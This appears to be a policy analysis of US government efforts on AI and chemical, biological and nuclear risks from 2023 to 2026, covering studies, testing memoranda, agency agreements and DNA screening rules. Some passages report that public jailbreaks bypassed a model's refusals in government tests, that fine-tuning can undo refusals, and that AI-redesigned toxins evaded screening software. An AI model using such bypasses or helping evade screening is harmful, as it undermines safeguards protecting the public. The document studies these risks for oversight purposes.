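The order called for a National Academies study of AI's biosecurity risks, the government's biological data and the use of AI for biodefense, and let the Secretary of Defense add a fourth subject. The published task statement does not include a fourth subject and limits the study to transmissible threats that could cause an epidemic or pandemic.

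Officials from the Defense Department and the White House briefed the committee on 21 June 2024, almost four months after the deadline for the contract. The signing date is not in the public record, so the department may still have met the deadline. The committee held three public meetings between August and October, and the National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025.

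The committee reviewed published research and heard from experts, but did not use classified information. It described its work as an assessment of what the tools could do, not of who might attack. It looked for "capability uplift", meaning how much a tool adds to what people could already do without it, at each stage of the cycle biological engineers use to design, build, test and learn. For a full assessment of the threat, it referred readers to a 2018 National Academies framework, which also considers how well a product would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and how well the authorities could respond.

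The study's scope excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, although the committee considered language models trained on biological data. Leaving out chatbots was a large omission, because non-experts are much more likely to use a chatbot than a protein design tool. The Homeland Security report had covered chatbots but relied on expert opinion, so neither of the two studies that Biden ordered in section 4.4(a) measured how much a chatbot helps a non-expert.

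### What the tools could and could not do

The committee judged three possible misuses, from the simplest to the most complex:

- **Toxins.** Existing tools could design toxins, or redesign known ones so that screening software might miss them. The harm would probably be local, because a toxin does not spread from person to person.
- **Existing pathogens.** Tools might predict some specific features linked to how severe a disease is, but poor data and the complexity of the biology limited them.
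- **New viruses.** No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

The committee mostly attributed this to a lack of data. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Scientists know much less about which parts of a virus's genome determine how it behaves. The National Academies noted that one database holds more than 15 million genomes of the COVID-19 virus, but scientists have measured the relevant properties in the laboratory for only a small fraction of them. Even for the harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, which have unusually good data, researchers needed repeated rounds of laboratory work to find AI designs that worked.

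The committee also thought that AI did little to help with the physical work. A design tool could reduce the number of candidates to test, but testing them would still require a laboratory and the skill to use it. The committee named automated laboratories as the development most likely to change this.

### Where later evidence has overtaken the study

The report's finding on new viruses was the first to become outdated. Within months, researchers used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, then made them in the laboratory and found that some worked. In her testimony to a House subcommittee that December, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) called this an important proof of concept for designing pathogens with AI. Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, one of the scientists behind the work, had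 surveyed the field for the committee behind the report in an appendix, *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025).

The committee's statement that no tool could design a new virus was out of date by the end of 2025. But the team started from a well-studied phage that infects *E. coli*, so the work was closer to redesigning a virus than inventing one, and phages do not infect people. No published experiment has contradicted the committee's narrower conclusion that AI tools could not design agents with epidemic or pandemic potential.

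The Microsoft team's paper in *Science* later supported the finding on toxins by confirming that redesigned toxins could get past screening software.

The judgement about laboratory work is harder to assess. Pannu cited a benchmark, ABC-Bench, on which the best language models outperformed most human experts at tasks such as operating laboratory robots and designing DNA fragments, and the models' code ran in a real laboratory. She also mentioned a new $47 million contract for an autonomous microbiology laboratory at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. On another benchmark, however, AI agents were still far from doing computational biology without help. These results suggest that the committee was right to watch automation, but by leaving out general chatbots it missed the kind of model that was becoming able to operate laboratory robots.

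### Watching data or withholding it

The committee treated new datasets as an early warning of new AI capabilities, because models need good data to learn from. It advised the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute to develop an "if-then" strategy. For example, if researchers compile data linking viral genomes to disease severity, officials should test whether AI models can now predict severity. If a model can, officials should watch for attempts to misuse it. The strategy would need thresholds that trigger a formal risk assessment, but the committee did not propose any.

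The National Academies committee opposed withholding large amounts of data from AI developers. It argued that nobody can identify in advance which records would enable a dangerous prediction but not a closely related useful one. Developers would therefore have to exclude whole categories of data, which would hinder research. The committee also considered this impractical because the most competitive models learn from all available data.

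Evo 2 is partial evidence against that last point, because its developers left a whole category of viruses out of the training data and the model remained useful for much else. This supports the committee's view that exclusion works by category, not by individual record. But it also suggests that a developer can exclude a category and still have a useful model, at least when its users can do without that category.

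Others think a narrower restriction is possible. According to Pannu, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, endorsed security controls on the small share of biological data most likely to enable misuse, as did more than 100 researchers at a conference in 2025. She compared these controls with privacy rules that scientists already accept. The National Institutes of Health, for instance, requires researchers to apply for access to some human genetic data. Its All of Us program is stricter, since approved researchers analyze records on the program's computers and cannot take away individual records or trained models.

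The committee also discussed All of Us but doubted that it was a suitable example for biological data in general, because its rules prevent researchers from using the data to train outside models. The comparison is also weak because officials can usually recognize a record that identifies a patient, while experts still disagree about which pathogen data are dangerous. The case for controls is strongest for planned datasets, because officials could consider the risk before publication.

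The committee advised federal agencies to create more public datasets for training AI and to monitor what models learned from them. But agencies can't take back copies of a public dataset, so officials who wait for a dangerous ability to emerge will be too late to restrict the data that produced it. The committee suggested that a risk-benefit assessment might be useful for research that could be misused, but didn't say who should do one or when.

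Most of the committee's other advice on data concerned quality. Somebody could corrupt AI models by inserting false records into the public databases they learn from. To prevent this, the committee wanted agencies to track who created each record and with which software. That would protect useful research, but it only partly addresses Biden's question about the risks of the government's own data.

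There is no public sign that the Defense Department or the AI Safety Institute adopted the if-then strategy. In December 2025 Pannu was still asking Congress to let the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), decide which biological models pose a risk to society. The advice to build better datasets had more support. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the biotechnology commission complained that laboratories and agencies organize their data differently. The *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act*, a House bill, would direct NIST to help set common standards.

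### The reviews of federal data

Section 4.7 dealt with a gap in the rules on government data. NIH had spent two decades developing data-sharing policies, but according to the National Academies, its main genomic policies concerned the privacy of human subjects, not the safety risks of publishing data on bacteria and viruses.

Privacy specialists are familiar with the order's concern that harmless datasets can become dangerous in combination. A hospital can remove names from its records, but someone who compares the dates of birth and postcodes with a list of voters may still identify some patients. In biology, one agency might publish the genomes of a group of viruses and another might publish measurements of the illness each virus causes. Both are ordinary research data, but together they form the kind of dataset the committee wanted officials to watch.

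Agencies cannot in practice check every combination of datasets. An agency with 1,000 datasets would have 499,500 pairs to consider, not counting larger combinations or anything published by universities and foreign governments. In a more realistic review, specialists would list the few kinds of information that a dangerous model would need, and agencies would check whether they held any of it. The order left the method to the Chief Data Officers Council.

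The council had until 26 July 2024 to develop its guidelines. On 30 December, its chair wrote in *CDO Council 2024 Review* (Dalboe, 2024) that it had developed "initial AI Security Guidelines" and submitted them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) "for further action". These are almost certainly the section 4.7 guidelines, although she does not mention the order. She does not say when the council finished them, so it may have met the deadline. OMB had apparently not issued them to agencies when she wrote, five months after the deadline.

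Unless the council finished by 24 July 2024, the agencies' 180 days for their own reviews ran out only after Trump revoked the order.

The agencies also lacked a settled list of what to review. OMB did not issue its full guidance on their data inventories until 15 January 2025, according to FedScoop's *White House finalizes OPEN Government Data Act guidance, restarts CDO Council*. The same day, OMB revived the Chief Data Officers Council, whose legal authority had lapsed in December. A bill described in *Senate Report 118-324* would have extended that authority for seven years.

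No agency has published a review, and probably few completed one. An agency that found a serious risk would have had good reason not to announce it, but it could have reported that it had checked. When the CDO Council described its priorities in 2026, it listed adopting AI responsibly, strengthening network security and expanding open data, and did not mention weapons risks.

The question has become more important since then, because the Trump administration's Genesis Mission is meant to combine federal scientific datasets so that AI can learn from them. Section 4.7 was concerned with such combinations of data. In her testimony, Pannu asked Congress to have the White House science office set out a formal framework for controlling biological data.

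### NIST's guidance on misuse

The National Academies committee pointed out that nobody knows what a model's score on a biology exam means for safety. NIST faced the same problem in writing its guidance for developers. The AI Safety Institute published a first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), on 26 July 2024, the day it was due. Biden had told NIST to "establish" guidelines, so a draft for comment only partly met the deadline.

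The draft set out a process but did not fix a level of acceptable risk. Suppose a company planning a new chatbot is worried about biological weapons. Before training the model, the company describes the people who might misuse it, such as a novice with little money or a trained biologist, and what help each would want. It then estimates the new model's abilities from those of earlier or smaller ones. It decides what level of risk it would not accept and plans how to stay below that level. It also protects the model's weights, since a thief could use them without any safeguards.

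The draft advised companies to test a model once it was built, including by having red-teamers try to get around its safeguards. If the risk was too high, a company could add safeguards, restrict who could use the model, or delay the release. The draft called for particular care before letting anyone download the weights, because a company can't recall them afterwards. After release, companies were to monitor for misuse, have a plan for responding, and publish information about the risks they found. The draft also encouraged them to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

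This left each company to set its own threshold, so two companies could follow the guidance correctly and reach opposite decisions about similar models. NIST had little choice, because there was no agreed measure of how much help with a weapon is too much, and NIST had no power to enforce one. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own frameworks with thresholds for biological and chemical risks, so the draft was probably more useful to developers that had not.

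The second draft of the guidance, published on 15 January 2025, included more on testing and a new appendix on chemical and biological misuse. It also put more emphasis on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. For example, a chatbot that repeats a textbook adds very little risk. This emphasis was partly a response to supporters of open models, who feared the guidance would discourage developers from releasing model weights.

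Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single model, but it can miss a gradual increase across several. If each of ten successive models made an attacker 5 percent more likely to succeed than the one before, each release would look like a small change, yet the attacker's chances would have risen by 63 percent in total. A developer can avoid this by comparing every new model with the same baseline, such as a person using only a search engine.

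Trump revoked the order five days after the second draft appeared. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 15 March 2025, but there is no public sign of a final version. Because the guidance was still in draft, until the revocation the order's interim list of test subjects probably applied to the reports that AI developers owed the Commerce Department. That list left out chemical and nuclear weapons.

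Biological design tools got less attention. In October 2024 the institute asked the public how developers should assess the safety of AI models built for chemistry and biology, but no guidance is known to have followed. Pannu told Congress in December 2025 that CAISI was testing whether companies' language models could help with biological threats, and that biological models "have not received the same treatment".

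## The national security memorandum, October 2024

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which he had asked for in section 4.8 of the 2023 order. It mostly concerns the government's own use of AI for military and intelligence work, but section 3.3 covers weapons risks. While NIST's draft guidance advised companies on testing their own models, this section directs federal agencies to run tests and divides the work by type of weapon.

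### Which agency tests for which threat

Biden gave the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the lead on chemical and biological weapons and told it to build a lasting ability to test the most advanced models before release, using unclassified methods. AISI needed the developer's consent to test a model and had no power to delay a release. It also became the government's main point of contact for AI developers. If AISI or another agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer and pass on any advice about reducing the risk.

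The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA. NNSA had already been testing Claude for six months, so Biden was partly confirming an existing arrangement, but his instructions went well beyond a partnership with one company. NNSA had to seek the ability to test models quickly, in classified and unclassified settings, with automated tests that it kept up to date and an interface for human red-teamers. It also needed the technical and legal means to bring in government, commercial and freely downloadable models.

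By April 2025 NNSA had to use this system to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. A company that handed over a model late could therefore still release it before the results were ready. NNSA had to test the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that can undo a model's refusals or add specialist knowledge.

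Each year the department had to send the president a summary of each evaluation, a judgement on whether its testing methods were adequate, and a recommendation on whether corrections were needed. The recommendation had to cover steps to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data. This requirement seems to address the possibility that a commercial chatbot might produce a weapons secret that the chatbot's owner is not cleared to hold.

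No single agency led classified testing for chemical and biological threats. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and AISI had to write a joint roadmap for it, Homeland Security had to supply expertise on the threats, and the Energy Department had to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. The United States has signed treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, and other countries could be suspicious of a secret government program that measures how well AI can help make them.

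### The deadlines

Each dated CBRN task in the memorandum fell due after Biden left office on 20 January 2025, the first of them 32 days later.

| Task | Agency | Deadline | Date (all after 20 January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek the ability to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department, through NNSA | 120 days | 21 February 2025 |
| Evaluate a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it | Energy Department | 180 days | 22 April 2025 |
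| Test at least two frontier models before release, including for help with biological or chemical weapons | AISI | 180 days | 22 April 2025 |
| Issue guidance for developers, including on measuring chemical and biological risks | AISI | 180 days | 22 April 2025 |
| Seek to convene universities and publishers on publishing biological and chemical models and data | National Science Foundation | 180 days | 22 April 2025 |
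| Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy Department, Homeland Security, AISI | 210 days | 22 May 2025 |
| Support the use of AI and supercomputers for biosafety and biosecurity | Defense, HHS, Energy Department, Homeland Security, National Science Foundation and others | 240 days | 21 June 2025 |
| Start a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy Department | 270 days | 21 July 2025 |
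| Send the president a first annual report on AI safety tests | AISI | 270 days | 21 July 2025 |
| Send the president a first annual assessment of nuclear and radiological tests | Energy Department | 270 days | 21 July 2025 |
| Develop guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer | OSTP, National Security Council staff, White House pandemic office | 540 days | 17 April 2026 |

Agencies also had to give AISI the results of any AI safety test within 30 days of finishing it, subject to the rules on classified information. This would have let one office see all the government's testing. The annual reports went to the president through the national security adviser, and the memorandum did not require anyone to send them to Congress or publish them.

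### Biological data, screening and defense

Most of the testing provisions applied to "frontier AI models", which the memorandum defines as general-purpose systems near the best available performance. Protein and DNA models such as ESM3 are not general-purpose, so AISI had no clear instruction to test them.

Other provisions of the memorandum covered biological models. The National Science Foundation had to try to convene universities and scientific publishers to write voluntary standards for publishing models, datasets and methods that could help someone cause harm. This was a softer version of the order's review of federal data, covering research the government does not own. Agencies releasing their own models trained substantially on biological or chemical data were to follow AISI's planned safety guidance where feasible. AISI is not known to have finished that guidance, so this duty probably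 never took effect.

The defensive work addressed the weak points that Homeland Security had identified that spring. Agencies had to support, as appropriate, new algorithms for screening DNA orders, tools for checking computer-based chemical and biological research, and medical countermeasures. They also had to support the screening of "complete orders or data streams" from cloud labs and biofoundries. This screening could reveal patterns that are invisible in any single order. OSTP had put off that problem until October 2026 in its framework for DNA sellers.

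### Voluntary tests and compulsory reports

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department, but the memorandum imposed no duty on companies. Biden invoked no statute that could compel a developer to hand over a model, and AISI was to test two models "subject to private sector cooperation".

The government could get better information this way, because AISI and NNSA could choose what to test instead of relying on the tests a company had chosen to run. Their tests also covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the order's interim list covered only biological ones.

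Voluntary testing is weakest with the companies that most need it, because a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. The memorandum's voluntary testing would have worked best alongside the order's compulsory reporting, which would have told officials that a large model was in training so they could ask to test it. If the developer refused, the government would at least have known. The Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule, so only the voluntary testing got much use.

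### The agreements with AI companies

AISI already had its first partners when Biden signed the memorandum. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced on 29 August 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that the agreements were not legally binding. NIST declined to publish them, citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers.

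The second gap has since narrowed. In May 2026 AISI's successor, CAISI, signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated the two original agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Neither announcement mentions Meta, which has let anyone download many of its models.

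By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weakened or no safeguards so that evaluators could see what a model could do, not just what it would refuse. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI has not said how many of these evaluations covered chemical or biological weapons.

### Two published tests

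In late 2024, AISI and its British counterpart published the results of two joint pre-release tests, each with a biological part. The first was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, two days before Biden signed the memorandum. The institutes shared their findings with the company before the release and published them on 19 November as *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

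For biology, the American institute gave the model multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. The model did about as well as three comparison models (its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview) and significantly worse than human experts on most of the questions. When the institute gave the model bioinformatics software, which biologists use to analyze sequences, the model's scores rose and sometimes exceeded those of the experts. Testing a model alone can therefore understate what a user could achieve by connecting it to ordinary scientific tools.

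The questions covered general research skills, and the test did not compare people working with and without the model, so it could not show whether Claude would help a novice make a weapon. The British institute withheld its own biological findings. Both institutes also tested the safeguards. The American institute used publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and these worked in most cases. The institutes described all their findings as preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

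OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. The second test, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Neither test had a section on chemical weapons, although Biden had named them in his instructions to AISI.

These two tests met the target of two models by April 2025 only if the first one counts, since AISI did that work before the memorandum existed. AISI may also have tested other models in that period without publishing the results.

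### The testing taskforce

On 20 November 2024 AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to coordinate the work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presented it as a way to carry out the memorandum's government-wide approach. AISI chaired it, and the first members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to work together on new tests, risk assessments and red-teaming, on subjects including all four kinds of CBRN threat.

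A standing group suits this work because the necessary knowledge and contacts are spread across agencies. The Energy Department holds classified nuclear information, the National Institutes of Health has expertise in pathogens, and AISI has relationships with AI companies. The taskforce continued under CAISI, and by May 2026 it had members from more than ten agencies. It is not known to have published any findings of its own.

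In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, CSIS proposed that CAISI test the most advanced biological design tools with the taskforce's help. This testing would fill the gap left by the memorandum's definition of a frontier model. CSIS also warned in the study that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened NIST and CAISI.

### Humans and nuclear decisions

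The White House published a companion document on the same day, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Unlike section 3.3, it covers the government's own AI systems. It prohibits agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose of removing a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

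The ban extends beyond the launch itself to the steps that inform the president's decision, such as judging whether a warning of an incoming attack is real. AI may help with those steps as long as a person remains "in the loop". The framework does not define that phrase, so it is unclear how much checking the person must do. An officer with two minutes to approve a computer's conclusion is arguably in the loop but has little time to check it.

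A second clause treats AI as "high impact" if it controls or significantly influences work on sensitive nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon. Agencies had to assess the risks of such systems and test them in realistic conditions before use.

Weeks later, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2025). This was a political statement, unlike the framework, which was an instruction to American agencies.

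### Replacement in June 2026

After the 2024 election the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, pointed out that Trump could cancel the memorandum on his first day in office, but that national security policy tends to change less between presidents than other policy does. That day he revoked the 2023 order but left the memorandum in place, even though it took its definitions from the order. The memorandum was still in place when *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, a 2025 Just Security podcast, discussed the new administration's policies.

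Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". In an accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), the administration called the old memorandum outdated and accused it of burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

All the deadlines in the table had passed by that date, the last of them seven weeks earlier, so the agencies' obligations were in force on every due date. How many deadlines the agencies met is mostly unknown. The roadmap and the annual reports were internal documents, and the guidance on computer-based research is not known to have been published.

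NSPM-11 assigns no tasks on testing models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Its main aim is to get the best commercial AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, without letting any supplier switch it off. It provides for testing, including standard methods from the intelligence agencies, a possible test range and joint red-teaming with willing companies, but these provisions mainly concern whether AI systems work reliably for the government and resist theft or attack. Trump did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. A classified annex, due within 90 days, could cover weapons risks.

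The replacement did not by itself stop the testing, which no longer depended on Biden's instructions. The Commerce Secretary has ordered CAISI to act as the companies' point of contact, and NNSA's work has its own budget and mission. But the agencies no longer have to report to the president every year, and NNSA no longer has to finish a first evaluation within 30 days. Those requirements would have helped a president judge whether testing was keeping up with new models.

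Outside analysts disagree about the change. The privacy group EPIC titled its analysis *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in NSPM-11 and an executive order that Trump had signed three days earlier. There is little sign of that caution on CBRN weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that the June order invites companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days, but officials decide which models qualify based on the models' hacking ability. Most of the best general models would probably qualify anyway, because they tend to be good at both hacking and biology, but a specialized biological model would not.

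"Associated guidance" almost certainly covers the 2024 framework, including its ban on taking humans out of nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 contains no equivalent ban, although in it Trump promises to safeguard the constitutional chain of command and holds commanders accountable for the lawful use of AI. He also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026, which would be the natural place to restore the ban.

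## The revocation of January 2025 and what outlived it

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, but kept Biden's national security memorandum until June 2026. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, and the AI order is 59th on the list. In the opening paragraphs, Trump complains about diversity programs, border policy, climate policy and inflation, but does not mention AI.

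Trump also ordered two reviews. The directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council had to examine everything the government had done under the 78 directives and rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to cancel. On 14 March, Trump cancelled more directives in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), but again left the AI memorandum in place.

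Three days after the revocation, Trump signed an order on AI alone, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Section 5 required his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the national security adviser to review all actions that agencies had taken under the 2023 order and identify any that might conflict with the new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. If that took time, they had to grant any exemptions the existing rules allowed in the meantime.

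The policy lists national security among the purposes of AI dominance, so an agency could have defended its work on weapons risks as consistent with it. The White House has not published the results of the review, and it is not known whether the advisers objected to any of the CBRN measures.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the date he gave when he notified Congress in March, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A White House fact sheet wrongly credits the order of 23 January with the revocation, and Epstein and colleagues also date it to that day. Trump had to notify Congress because Biden's order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. He told Congress that the emergency remained in effect.

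### The arguments for and against revocation

The White House gave its reasons in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), its fact sheet of 23 January. It calls the 2023 order dangerous and accuses Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control" on AI developers and threatening American technological leadership. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the new policy was to make America "the world capital in artificial intelligence" (Axios, 2025). Axios also reported that industry had been asking the government to focus on specific risks and assess how existing laws applied to AI.

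The complaint about burden is weak for the CBRN provisions. Only the reporting duty in section 4.2 bound companies, and BIS had estimated that its proposed rule would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. The complaint about control is stronger, because BIS had reserved the right to ask developers about any national security risk. A later administration could have used that right to demand much more information without asking Congress.

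The CBRN provisions were close to what industry said it wanted because they addressed specific risks. But Trump revoked the whole order, including these narrow provisions.

Biosecurity specialists mostly criticized the uncertainty that followed the revocation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* calls the revocation a "setback" because it put the standing of the DNA screening framework in question. Epstein and colleagues warn that uncertainty over the rules can damage research. However, the revocation does not explain every failure, since NIST and Homeland Security were already late with their DNA screening work when Trump took office.

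### Why revocation did not cancel finished work

Revoking an executive order ends the president's instruction to officials but does not undo what they have already done. Trump's orders reflect this by telling agencies to review and rescind their earlier actions, which would have been unnecessary if the revocation had already cancelled them.

The Homeland Security report of 2024 had no legal force to lose, so anyone can still use it as advice. The National Academies did their biosecurity study under a Defense Department contract that continued until one of the parties ended it. The national security memorandum was a separate directive, so revoking the executive order did not cancel it.

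A university that accepts a federal award agrees to its conditions, and the power to set those conditions comes mainly from the agency's own statutes. The Department of Energy (2024) had told its grant officers to include the DNA screening condition in awards from all new DOE and NNSA funding notices and in awards made without competition. Once a university signed such an award, the condition bound it until the department changed the terms. But after 20 January 2025, no presidential instruction required agencies to keep adding the condition to new awards.

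The status of the framework itself was the hardest to determine, because most of its force came from a funding condition in the revoked order. The first question in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide for buyers and providers was whether the revocation had rescinded the framework.

### Provision by provision

The table shows what had become of each CBRN provision by mid-November 2026.

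| Section | Task | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | NIST guidance on misuse of AI models | Lapsed quietly | Second draft in January 2025, no known final version |
| 4.1(b) | Energy Department tools for testing models | Continued under another authority | NNSA still tests models, with its own mission and budget |
| 4.2 | Company reports on large models | Ended | BIS never finished its rule |
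| 4.4(a)(i) | Homeland Security report on CBRN threats | Finished in 2024, but its recommendations lapsed quietly | No known follow-up, and Congress has split up the programs of the office that wrote it |
| 4.4(a)(ii) | National Academies study | Finished under its contract | Report in March 2025 |
| 4.4(b)(i) | DNA screening framework | Replaced | 2026 screening policy |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | NIST standards for DNA screening | Continued under another authority | Monthly tests since August 2025 |
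| 4.4(b)(iii) | Screening as a condition of research funding | Replaced | Trump repeated the instruction in May 2025. Enforcement before November 2026 is not known |
| 4.4(b)(iv) | Homeland Security stress tests | Lapsed quietly | No known method or annual report |
| 4.7(a) | Guidelines for reviewing federal data | Lapsed quietly | With the White House budget office since 2024, apparently unpublished |
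| 4.7(b) | Agencies' data reviews | Not known | No agency has published one |
| 4.8 | National security memorandum | Replaced | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
| 12 | White House AI Council | Ended | The council existed only under the order |

The work that continued had funding or a mission that did not depend on the order. NNSA has to understand nuclear threats whoever is president, and NIST had partners who wanted a test for DNA screening. The tasks that lapsed were mostly unfinished guidance, which agencies had little reason to complete once nobody was asking for it. The order's only direct legal duty on AI developers also ended.

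### From AISI to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute belonged to NIST, so revoking the order did not abolish it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a move away from regulation and told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center would also assess foreign AI systems and remain the industry's main contact for voluntary testing.

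For CBRN work, the change was smaller than the new name suggests, since chemical and biological weapons stayed on the list and the Energy Department already led on nuclear ones. The change fits a wider shift in federal policy that the Congressional Research Service describes, from AI safety (making models behave as people want) toward AI security (protecting AI and other systems from attack).

CAISI's position is less secure than its predecessor's was in late 2024. Because Biden's memorandum is gone, CAISI's testing role depends mostly on the Commerce Secretary, who can change it without consulting anyone outside the administration.

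### The AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 also gave Trump's advisers 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to write an AI action plan. The law firm Paul Hastings counted more than 90 federal actions in the plan, which the White House published that month. According to TIME, the first part recommends that agencies identify, revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and threatens to limit AI-related funding for states with burdensome laws.

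The plan nevertheless asked for more DNA screening than Biden had. Its biosecurity section, near the end, has three recommendations:

- Every institution that receives federal money for scientific research should have to use DNA providers that screen sequences and verify customers, with enforcement in place of voluntary attestation.
- OSTP should bring government and industry together to create a way for providers to share information about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers.
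- CAISI should work with national security agencies and research institutions to build and update tests of AI models for national security risks.

The first of these would have applied beyond the life sciences, unlike Biden's funding condition. The second addressed buyers who split an order among several sellers, a problem that OSTP had left to future versions of its framework. Epstein and colleagues took the plan as a sign that screening remained a priority for the administration. But the plan contained only recommendations, and someone still had to write the rule for the screening proposals.

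### "Revise or replace"

Trump had already ordered that rule on 5 May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Most of the order concerns "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. Section 4(b) gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to "revise or replace" the 2024 framework. Providers were to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, the same words Biden had used.

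The order was tougher than Biden's on enforcement. Section 7 requires agencies to add new terms to every life-science grant and contract:

- The recipient agrees that following the order is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This makes it harder to argue later, in a suit over false claims for federal money, that a breach was too minor to matter.
- The government may treat a researcher's violation as a violation by the university or company that employs them.
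- A violator may lose its current funding at once and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

These penalties apply to people and institutions that receive federal money. A DNA provider that falsely claimed to screen its orders would lose customers if the claim were exposed, but section 7 does not penalize it unless it has a federal grant or contract of its own.

Trump also addressed buyers without federal funding, whom Biden's condition had not covered. He gave OSTP until 1 November 2025 to develop a strategy that included screening their orders, and required it to draft legislation wherever the government lacked the necessary powers.

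NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the stronger screening requirements but warned that other parts of the order endangered research that protects Americans from biological threats.

### What buyers and sellers were told

Trump did not say which screening rules would apply until OSTP finished the new ones, but he was clearer about gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that a separate 2024 policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 and that institutions had prepared for it. Two days after Trump's order, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) withdrew its notice on that policy and told researchers to pause any dangerous gain-of-function work until a new policy arrived, but did not mention DNA screening.

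The health department added a short notice to its web page on the framework, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The notice said that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that the page would change once a new one was available. It did not specify whether to follow the existing framework in the meantime, and the notice was still on the page in September 2026.

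Universities had little information to pass on. Penn State listed the screening requirements of NIH and the Energy Department on a web page and promised more information when it became available. Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* quoted the 90-day instruction and mistakenly described the 2024 framework as an executive order.

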